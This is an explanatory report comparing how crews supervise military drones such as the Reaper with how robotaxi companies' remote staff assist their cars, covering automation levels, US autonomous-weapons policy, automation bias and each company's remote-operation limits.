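# Human supervision of military drones and its lessons for robotaxis

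## How military drones and robotaxis are supervised from a distance

In remote supervision, a distant person monitors, helps or commands a vehicle that partly or fully controls itself. Military crews have worked this way for decades with drones, aircraft that fly with no one aboard. Companies that run robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver, now do it too. Their staff work in offices, some on another continent, and help when a car's software cannot decide what to do.

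Military drone crews and robotaxi companies' remote staff both sit in front of screens and have to judge a distant scene from video. They do quite different things for their vehicles, though, and a slow or missing answer has different results in the air than on a street.

### A Reaper mission from take-off to landing

The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed drone that the US Air Force flies for surveillance and strikes. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), its basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras, laser and weapons. A mission coordinator joins them when needed. The pilot and sensor operator sit side by side in a ground control station, the workstation from which a crew flies or supervises a drone.

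A typical mission uses two crews. A launch and recovery crew at an airfield near the area of operations starts the engine, taxis and takes off. This crew controls the drone by direct radio, which has almost no delay but needs a clear line of sight between the antenna and the aircraft. Once the drone is in the air, they hand it to a mission crew in the continental United States, who control it by satellite. The Air Force calls this arrangement remote split operations, and uses it because fewer people deploy abroad and one site can control flights in several places.

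The mission crew then flies the drone to the area of interest and watches it, often for a very long time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* puts the aircraft's endurance at 27 hours, or 34 for the extended-range version, which is longer than any crew can sit through, so people change over mid-flight. The U.S. Air Force's manual for these crews, *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), allows only one position to change at a time, so that someone is always monitoring the aircraft. The person leaving must pass on anything unusual, and the person arriving is responsible for getting a full briefing. The incoming pilot in command, who will have final responsibility for the flight, decides whether it is safe to swap. In quiet stretches above 2,000 feet, a single qualified pilot may operate the drone without a sensor operator in the other seat.

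In a strike, the sensor operator can mark the target with a laser (Bentley, 2022, *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*), and the aircraft fires a missile only on the crew's command. At the end of the flight, the launch and recovery crew takes back control of the drone by direct radio and lands it, and everyone who took part debriefs.

The Air Force is moving away from this two-crew pattern. Line-of-sight equipment ties operations to established airfields and requires specialized aviators and large transport aircraft, according to a SatNews (2024) report on a Marine Corps squadron that flew a mission without it. With a satellite link, the distant mission crew can taxi, take off and land the drone as well as fly the mission. Mobility Engineering Technology's *MQ-9 Reapers Demonstrate New Capabilities* describes Air Force special operations crews demonstrating this in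 an exercise. The 2023 manual pairs satellite control with automatic take-off and landing, and calls for a "mindset shift" from crews while units use the old and new methods side by side. The drones still need staff at the airfield. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that ten maintainers traveled to Grand Forks, North Dakota, to sustain visiting Reapers, with two avionics technicians trained to help with satellite launches and recoveries.

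### A robotaxi trip on which the car asks for help

Much of the public record on robotaxi staff dates from early 2026. On February 3, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey, the senator wrote to seven US operators of automated vehicles to ask about their remote operations. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. The companies were describing themselves to a legislator, and they withheld a good deal. Waymo, which operates more than 3,000 cars in six US cities, declined to disclose how often its cars request help.

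A Waymo car's automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the car without a human driver, can request help from a remote assistant, a person who gives the car information or advice. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where cones stand in an unusual pattern and the system cannot establish which lane they close. The system sends a question to the assistant, who sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene came about. The assistant might answer that the cones close the right lane. The system, which stays in control throughout, checks the answer against current sensor data and continues the trip.

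Waymo told Markey that the time from a car's request to the arrival of a human assistant's answer averages "a matter of seconds". It also said the software resolves most of its questions before an answer arrives, though it gave no figure for this in the letter. After answering, the assistant returns to a common pool and takes a request from another car. When a factual answer is not enough, the assistant can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider. If the car stops and cannot resume by itself, Waymo may send roadside staff to retrieve it manually.

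Motional, whose remote staff work in Las Vegas, describes a slightly different order, in which the car first comes to a safe stop, then sends the center a description of the situation and a proposed plan. A remote assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area.

Remote assistants are only part of the staff. In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025), written for MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues studied operations centers and collected data at two of them. Rider support staff talk with passengers about matters such as a changed destination or a medical emergency. Other staff monitor the whole fleet on dashboards. Incident responders deal with crashes and their aftermath, and local teams recover and maintain the cars on site. Some centers assign each assistant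 a fixed set of cars to follow. Others use a queue, so the next free assistant takes the next request and has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly.

Waymo uses a pool of remote assistants who take requests from a queue. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any one time. Roughly half its assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The most senior form an Event Response Team, based only in the United States, which handles collisions, police and towing. At most moments, nobody is watching most Waymo cars, whereas a Reaper normally has two people to itself.

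### In the loop, on the loop, driving, assisting

Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when an automated system cannot take a given action until a person approves or commands it. The approvals May Mobility describes in its driverless service fit this definition. The vehicle proposes a driving choice outside its pre-approved behavior, and a remote assistant approves it.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Some delivery drones over Dallas fly this way. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a profile in MIT Technology Review, reports that Trevor Wischnewsky oversees up to ten drones at once for the company FlyTrex. He does not fly them, but when the wind suddenly picked up seconds after one took off, he stepped in and returned it safely.

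Neither phrase describes Waymo's assistants well. They do not watch the cars, so they are not on the loop, and the car can proceed without their answer to most questions, so they are not in the loop either. Companies also use the terms loosely. Zoox, another robotaxi operator, told Markey that its remote staff are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Even then, the car's own system decides whether to follow their advice, so their role is weaker than the strict definition requires. It is safer to ask whether a car needs a person's approval for a specific action, such as crossing a solid line or backing out of a blocked street, because the answer may differ between maneuvers.

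In remote driving, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes the car in real time, whereas in remote assistance the person supplies information or advice while the car's own system keeps driving. Tesla permits remote driving only after every other way of freeing a car has failed. The operator can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour.

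A remote driver needs an up-to-date picture at every moment, but a remote assistant's advice can be slightly out of date without causing harm, provided that the car reliably checks it against the street before acting. Most of the companies' case depends on that condition. Drones differ from robotaxis here, because a pilot who controls a Reaper by satellite is doing something closer to remote driving than to remote assistance.

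### Cummings's argument

Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, argues that robotaxi companies are making many of the mistakes that the US military made in its early drone years. She is a former US Navy fighter pilot who, as a doctoral student, became one of the first researchers to study how to improve the remote supervision of drones, partly by sitting beside operators in their trailers. She makes the argument in a 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* reports. She groups the mistakes under delay, workstation design, operator workload, training, and contingency planning.

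According to Axios, the headings share the view that remote operations are a critical safety system, not just a support feature. The companies disagree. Aurora's safety requirements say that if nobody answers, the truck should still carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers. If the vehicles behave as the companies describe, a slow or confused assistant delays the passenger but has very little effect on safety. Otherwise, the problems on Cummings's list could hurt people.

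Rudin and colleagues sensibly recommend that a company develop, test and run remote assistance as safety-critical until it has enough evidence that the process introduces no safety risk. This puts the burden of proof on the company, rather than on critics who might otherwise have to wait for a crash to show that remote staff can cause harm. They add that early operations centers may affect safety even where the company intended them only to keep trips on schedule, and that the industry has not clearly defined the boundary between the two roles.

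### The physical differences

Some of the five headings are mainly about people, and fatigue or poor training affects a person in much the same way whether they supervise a drone or a robotaxi. Others depend on what the vehicle does while the person is thinking or the connection is down. For those, lessons from drones apply to robotaxis only to the extent that the physical situations are similar.

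A drone like the Reaper needs airspeed to stay up, so it cannot stop, but it can circle while its crew works out a problem. Its fuel lasts up to 27 hours, so the crew often has plenty of time, and a circling drone is usually in nobody's way. A car can stop within seconds, and companies rely on this. When an automated car cannot continue its trip, its system should bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, ideally at the roadside. But a stopped car may block a junction or an ambulance, and ten minutes in a city lane can hold up a whole street. Rudin and colleagues point out that an automated truck at highway speed may create a danger by stopping suddenly before it requests help. Tesla justifies its low-speed remote driving by the need to promptly move a car that has stopped in a bad place, without waiting for someone to reach it.

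Most airspace is much less crowded than streets. A Reaper can fly as high as 50,000 feet, and its crew must be able to coordinate with air traffic control. A robotaxi passes within a few feet of pedestrians and cyclists who coordinate with no one. In a video that Waymo cites in its letter, an assistant suggests a route, but the car delays taking it because its sensors have detected a cyclist about to enter the path. The suggestion was safe when the assistant made it but became unsafe a moment later. Drone crews face similarly small margins during take-off and landing, when the Air Force traditionally put a crew beside the runway with a direct radio link. A robotaxi has margins that small whenever it is driving. The contrast is weaker for small delivery drones. Several companies now fly them over Dallas, and Newsroom America describes a shared network through which the aircraft exchange coordinates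 in real time to help avoid collisions.

Military drones and robotaxis also use different communication links. Satellites let a crew in the United States control a drone over a desert or an ocean with no ground equipment nearby, but the signal has to travel up to the satellite and down again. Robotaxis use cellular networks, which Axios calls "sometimes spotty". The distances are usually shorter, and a company can choose to operate only where coverage is good, but it can't control when a neighborhood loses power. After Waymo had trouble during a local outage, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford suggested that the same outage might have taken down wireless service, cutting the cars off from the help they needed with the unusual road conditions. This was speculation, and the center had not asked Waymo what backup links it has. Still, only ground fleets face the risk that one local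 failure will leave many cars needing human help and unable to get it.

Finally, robotaxis carry passengers, while military drones have no one aboard and sometimes carry weapons. A Reaper can carry Hellfire missiles and laser-guided bombs, so a crew's worst error may kill bystanders on the ground. But because the aircraft is empty, a commander can risk losing it at only a financial cost. The Air Force prices a set of four, with their ground stations and satellite link, at $56.5 million in 2011 dollars. A robotaxi company has no such option. Its remote staff have to consider an untrained rider who may be frightened or ill, and police officers and paramedics who may need the car moved. After a shooting in Austin, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) concluded that the incident had exposed the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public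 needs urgent intervention. Waymo alone was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week by then, so even rare emergencies will happen regularly somewhere in the fleet.

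## Dividing authority between a drone and its crew

A drone's crew and its onboard software share the work of every flight, in proportions that vary by task. Software may hold the wings level while a person decides where the aircraft goes and whether it fires. Calling the whole aircraft "autonomous" or "remotely piloted" hides this division, so engineers describe the division task by task.

### Ten levels and four functions

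Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the standard scale of automation at MIT in 1978, in a report on undersea robots that people controlled from the surface. Most engineers now use a slightly reworded version, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the human makes every decision and takes every action |
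| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

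The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for safety because it changes what happens when the operator is distracted or the link fails. In those cases, the system does not carry out a proposed action at level 5, where the human is in the loop, but goes ahead with it at level 6, where the human is on the loop. The operator's screen could look almost identical at both levels, with a proposed action and a button.

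The 2000 paper also split any task into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level of automation. In a Reaper strike, a tracker can keep the camera on a moving truck once the sensor operator has locked it on, so part of the gathering is automatic. People work out who is in the truck and decide whether to attack it, so analysis and choice are close to level 1. Carrying out the strike is highly automated after release, because the missile steers itself toward the laser spot.

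Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to choose each level of automation first by its effect on the human, including workload, awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. By these criteria, designers can easily justify letting a drone hold its own altitude, but would find it very hard to justify letting it fire a missile.

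### Three kinds of drone, function by function

Crews command the Army's Gray Eagle and the Air Force's Global Hawk mainly with a keyboard and mouse, setting routes and choosing from menus, whereas Air Force pilots traditionally flew Predators and Reapers with a stick and throttle. The Gray Eagle is a close relative of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, and carries the same Hellfire missiles. The Global Hawk is a large, unarmed surveillance drone that flies at very high altitude.

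| Function | Predator and Reaper, flown manually | Gray Eagle | Global Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilization | Pilot, with an autopilot that can hold height, speed and heading | Autopilot | Autopilot |
| Route | Pilot steers or sets a course | Operator enters points on a map | Aircraft follows a plan loaded before take-off, which the pilot can change |
| Take-off and landing | Pilot, by hand | Automatic, on command | Automatic, on command |
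| Sensor pointing | Sensor operator | Operator | Largely planned in advance, with changes by the crew |
| Target identification | Crew and analysts | Crew and analysts | Analysts on the ground |
| Weapon release | Crew | Crew | No weapons |

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Cummings (2017) set out a framework to explain why automation spread down this table in roughly this order. Keeping an aircraft steady is a skill. A pilot compares the gauge readings with what they should be and corrects the difference, and a computer can do that with equations if its sensors are good. Following a route mostly means applying rules. A drone's software needs a satellite position and a map of preferred routes, obstacles and no-fly zones, and the sky has few obstacles to complicate the plan.

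When a situation matches no rule, or several at once, a person has to reason from a mental picture of what is going on. Experts do this quickly, partly by intuition. Cummings placed weapon release among the tasks that need this kind of reasoning. A drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base by itself, and many countries already had missiles that did so. But in 2017 no computer could find a particular person and judge that a weapon would kill nobody else. Machine vision has improved enormously since then, but recognizing a type of vehicle is much easier than knowing who is inside it, and better recognition does not by itself settle whether an attack is lawful.

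The Predator and Reaper long had less automation than their reputation suggested. Schroer, a Predator pilot in the Air National Guard, wrote in *Autonomous Warplanes* (2016) that they were less automated than most aircraft with people aboard. Schroer said they had "essentially no autonomous capability" apart from a limited ability to follow a programmed route home after losing contact. Schroer used "autonomous" narrowly, for a machine that assesses its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. This definition excludes an autopilot that holds 20,000 feet as instructed.

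In all three designs, the crew can overrule the software's route as long as the link works, but the method differs. A Reaper pilot can take over from the autopilot with the stick. A Global Hawk pilot has no stick and very little control over the aircraft's movements, but keeps full authority over its destination and can send new commands, such as a different altitude or an early return, for the autopilot to carry out.

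The Army's Gray Eagle shows most clearly that the level of automation can be set separately for each function. It takes off and lands without anyone touching a flight control, but it fires only when a soldier commands it to.

### Automatic take-off and landing

The services disagreed longest about landing. The Army wanted drones that soldiers could operate without years of flight training, so it bought aircraft that landed themselves. The Air Force had trained pilots land its drones by hand, using the view from a nose camera, though they could not feel the aircraft move. The pilots used a direct radio link because the delay of a satellite link makes landing by hand dangerous.

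Automatic landing was available throughout. The Global Hawk flew under automatic control from its first flight in 1998. In 2013 the Navy's experimental X-47B landed itself on an aircraft carrier, the USS George H. W. Bush, which is harder than landing on a runway. Crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada first landed a Reaper automatically in August 2018, five years before the operations manual that pairs automatic landing with satellite control.

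The best-known accident figures come from before the Air Force's change. In a 2004 review of military drone accidents, Kevin Williams of the Federal Aviation Administration found that human factors played a part in about a fifth of those involving the Army's Shadow, a small drone that landed automatically, and about two thirds of those involving the Predator. This comparison is weak evidence for automatic landing, though advocates like it. The two aircraft had only a few dozen accidents between them. The share of accidents involving human error also depends on how often the aircraft itself fails, so a drone with an unreliable engine will have a low share even if its operators make as many mistakes as anyone else's. The Shadow also differed from the Predator in size, launch method and mission, as well as in how it landed.

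A fair test of automatic landing would compare accidents per landing for the same aircraft, flown by hand and then automatically. The Reaper could in principle provide this comparison, but the Air Force introduced satellite control of landings over the same period, so an analyst would have to separate the effects of the two changes. Even without that test, the case for automatic landing is good because landing is repetitive, the goal is precise and the sensors are mature. In Cummings's framework, such skills are the easiest to automate.

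Automation moves some errors from operation to planning. In December 1999, a Global Hawk landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California, then accelerated toward 155 knots while taxiing and ran off the pavement. Planning software had put that taxi speed in the mission plan, and nobody had caught it. A pilot controlling the throttle would not have made this mistake. With the drone, preventing it depended on someone finding one absurd number in a long file days or weeks earlier.

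### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on who may decide to fire. It requires designers to leave the people who command and operate a weapon room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on November 21 of that year. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it that January but kept almost the same wording for this central requirement. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the new text "a clarification, not a major change".

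The 2023 directive does not require a human to approve every shot, though many people read it as promising this. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it sets out how the department may approve such weapons. That procedure would be unnecessary if a human had to approve every engagement.

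A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may by itself find, track and identify possible targets, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. In the four-function model, designers can automate gathering, analysis and execution almost completely, and the weapon will still be semi-autonomous.

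The directive never defines "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the term was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. The rest of the directive makes it somewhat more specific. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get an operator's input before continuing. Controls must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

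A commander can exercise the required judgment before launch by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon. For example, the Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmitters and dives on them. Before launch, someone decides that every radar in a certain area is a fair target, and nobody approves the individual strikes. Just Security describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

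Weapons in the autonomous category normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Among other things, the officials must verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as a supervised gun or missile battery that protects a base or a crewed ship from incoming weapons, which may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

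The directive excludes much of what ordinary drones do. It does not apply to unarmed aircraft, so it does not limit how autonomous a Global Hawk can be. It also does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and it lists laser-guided munitions as an example.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity about human judgment. The department has a sound reason for its flexible wording, since a strict approval requirement would rule out defenses that protect crews from missiles. But the wording also makes it hard for an outsider to say what would violate the directive. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) confirmed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. When DefenseScoop sought details for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to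 discuss the review process for any specific system. The public therefore has little evidence of how strictly officials apply the published standard.

The boundary between the two categories can move during an attack. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation counts as a specific target group, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a human has selected those targets.

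### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 text remained in force throughout 2025. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The deadline fell in early September, but 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the government had published no new version by late September.

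The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for reliable, controllable systems, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That definition describes a human on the loop, who steps in after something has started to go wrong. It does not require a human to approve actions beforehand. The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable or alter an AI system on which US forces depend, which makes the supplier a third party in the question of who can override whom. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had already fought over the supplier's role in February, when Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic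 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

Congress pushed partly in the other direction. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how an update written in 90 days would protect US troops from friendly fire, and set a deadline of June 26 for the answers (Gallego, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill, finished by the Senate Armed Services Committee on June 10, that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add detail about what that involves. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or stop an attack, and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. Like the directive, the draft does not require a person to approve each attack, and the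 committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The administration pushed for looser rules in international negotiations. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, US and Russian diplomats forced the removal of several safeguards from a draft United Nations text in September, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The text had no legal force, and the removal did not change the rules for US crews. But it suggests that the administration did not want an international commitment to human review while it was rewriting its own policy.

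### Collaborative Combat Aircraft and self-guiding attack drones

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. A fighter pilot has no attention to spare for flying a second aircraft by hand, so the drones are designed to fly themselves. General Atomics's YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed at the end of October. Anduril chose to test its aircraft semi-autonomously from the beginning, with an operator giving commands and the software carrying them out. The company said that nobody was flying it from the ground with a stick and throttle.

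The Air Force has also divided the software into two layers. A person sets a task, such as searching an area, and the mission software turns it into maneuvers. The flight software, which comes from the aircraft's manufacturer, has to keep the aircraft flying safely and within its physical limits. The mission software can come from a different company. The Air Force has said that a human will authorize any use of weapons. If that human also chooses the targets, the aircraft is semi-autonomous under the directive, even though it is otherwise far more automated than a Reaper. Human authorization is a policy requirement, and a later policy could relax it on the same aircraft.

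Anduril's Altius, a smaller drone that can carry a warhead, can find and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort, which would put a human in the loop. The same drone could operate at level 5 or level 6, depending on its settings and the crew's orders.

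In Ukraine, jamming has moved more authority from crew to drone than any doctrine has. A small attack drone is most likely to lose its video link near the target, where jammers are strong and the drone is flying low, so engineers on both sides have added software that steers it for the last stretch. The pilot flies toward the target, marks a vehicle on the screen and confirms it. Onboard vision then keeps the vehicle in the center of the image and guides the drone into it, with or without a link. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), estimated that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

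Under the US definitions, a drone like this is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But if the link fails and a civilian car then pulls up beside the marked vehicle, nobody can call the drone off. By contrast, a Reaper's crew can sometimes divert a laser-guided missile in flight by steering the laser spot away from people.

The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, had somewhat more autonomy. Just Security reports that operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their path after losing the signal and identify targets with onboard vision. Russia's V2U has more autonomy still, if Ukrainian intelligence is right. It reportedly looks for targets, chooses one and attacks without an operator, which would make it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. That account comes from Russia's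 enemy, and outsiders have had trouble settling such cases before, since an autonomous attack and a remotely controlled one can leave the same wreckage. After a 2021 United Nations report on Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked people autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed it.

### Whether human approval is a real check

All of these arrangements rely on a person who can refuse an attack. That person often knows about the target only through the machine proposing the attack, and may have seconds to decide. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems the aid did not flag or to take wrong actions it recommended.

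Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid fails in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that was usually right. All the students had instruments that were always right, and the experimenters told them so. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

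Professional pilots did little better than the students in a related experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. Airline pilots in a simulator received a false warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed a normal engine. Pilots had said in interviews that a warning message alone would not be enough to make them shut down an engine, but nearly all of those in the simulator did so. Many later remembered supporting signs of fire that had never appeared. An investigator who asks an operator what was on the screen before a wrong decision may therefore get an inaccurate answer.

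In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman tested people on a task closer to a drone crew's. Eighteen participants matched weapons to targets in a simulation, with different kinds of automated help. Reliable help made them faster. But when generally reliable automation made a mistake, accuracy suffered more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organized the information. People may therefore judge better from well-organized information without a recommendation than from a ranked list with one answer highlighted.

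In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both people aboard. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew believed they were the target. British investigators found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The crew followed procedure when they decided to fire, but they did not catch the computer's mistake.

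Military officials respond to this evidence by pointing out that people also misidentify targets without computers, when they are tired, frightened or badly placed to see. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment in weapons, yet opens with a 27-hour firefight that Ramos's own Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. Schroer hoped that autonomous aircraft would react faster than pilots, make fewer mistakes and never tire. On this view, automation should be judged by comparing a person using the machine with a person working without it, and reliable automation could prevent more wrongful deaths than automation bias causes. The directive also addresses some known causes of error by requiring realistic tests, readable controls and trained operators.

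Some evidence suggests that training helps. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn later published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an algorithm. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. But the participants were members of the public, and knowing about AI differs from completing a military course. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research in 2010, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Better training is still worthwhile, but it does not justify assuming that few errors will remain.

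The reply works best for the traditional Reaper mission. Its crew may watch a building for hours while analysts study the same video, and can compare what they see with reports from troops on the ground. They have time and at least some independent evidence. An operator who receives a machine's list of targets during a fast attack also counts as a human in the loop, but may have neither the time nor the evidence to check the list. In that case, the operator's approval adds little except a person to hold responsible.

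A commander can measure the difference during exercises by having testers insert wrong recommendations among the right ones and count how many the operators reject at realistic speed. If operators approve nearly everything, the approval step is nominally at level 5 but works much like level 6 or 7. The record-keeping in the Senate committee's draft would help investigators look for the same pattern in real operations if the records show what the operator saw and how long the decision took, as well as which button the operator pressed.

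## Dividing authority between a robotaxi and its remote staff

In a drone strike, software may recommend a target, and a person can reject it. Robotaxi companies say their systems work the other way, with a person giving advice that the car's software can reject. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies that answered the senator in early 2026 assured him that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. How much protection this gives depends on what the car asked and whether it can check the reply.

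### From the car's question to the human's answer

A robotaxi requests help from remote staff when its automated driving system detects that it is uncertain. If the system misreads a scene but registers no uncertainty, it sends no request, and remote staff get no chance to correct it. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggests in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed help.

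Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 and stopped with her underneath. The car sent a crash alert to Cruise's remote center, but its software had misdiagnosed the collision. The car began to pull over without waiting for an answer and dragged the woman along the street.

Waymo's cars keep driving if they can while they request help from remote staff, whereas Motional's usually stop first. Waymo's may also request help as an extra precaution, even when the system could confidently proceed without it. A reply that arrives after the software has resolved the problem is harmless. Replies have the most influence when a car has stopped and is waiting, because they can set it moving.

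Waymo's software passes each request to an available assistant whose certification covers that type of question. Some requests only involve checking whether a cabin is empty or clean, while harder ones involve finding a path around an obstacle. Tesla's operators work from a queue and can connect only to a car the software assigns them.

The assistant then studies the scene. Zoox's remote staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see its planned next move.

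May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion from remote staff. It also blocks expired commands, so a reply should not take effect after the scene has changed. Resolving one problem may take several exchanges. In Waymo's video of the cyclist, the car waits for the road to clear and backs up to make space, and the assistant then proposes a path back into traffic.

### What each company lets its staff do

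The companies' letters to Markey, written in February and March 2026, describe very different amounts of authority under similar job titles.

| Company | What remote staff can send | Whether they can move the vehicle directly |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Approval of the vehicle's proposal, or a suggestion | No |
| Motional | Approval of the car's plan, another path, or a direction to move or stop | No |
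| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | No |
| Zoox | A reading of the scene, or a suggested path | No |
| Waymo | Answers to questions, or a suggested lane or path | Only with a 2 mph tool for a stopped car |
| Tesla | Advice, a new path or destination, a short nudge forward or back, door locks, reboots | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

Aurora left remote steering, braking and acceleration out of its trucks, so hackers can't exploit those controls and staff can't misuse them by mistake.

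Waymo built its tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of its Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of traffic. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. In the same answer, Waymo told Markey that no human can start driving its cars remotely. This claim is fair if driving means steering continuously, but a person using the tool would still decide when the car moves and in which direction. Waymo did not say whether the car's sensors could block the movement.

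Tesla gives its staff the most power but restricts how they can use it. The software enforces the 10 mph cap, lets staff take control only at 2 mph or below, and limits acceleration. It also checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting any command.

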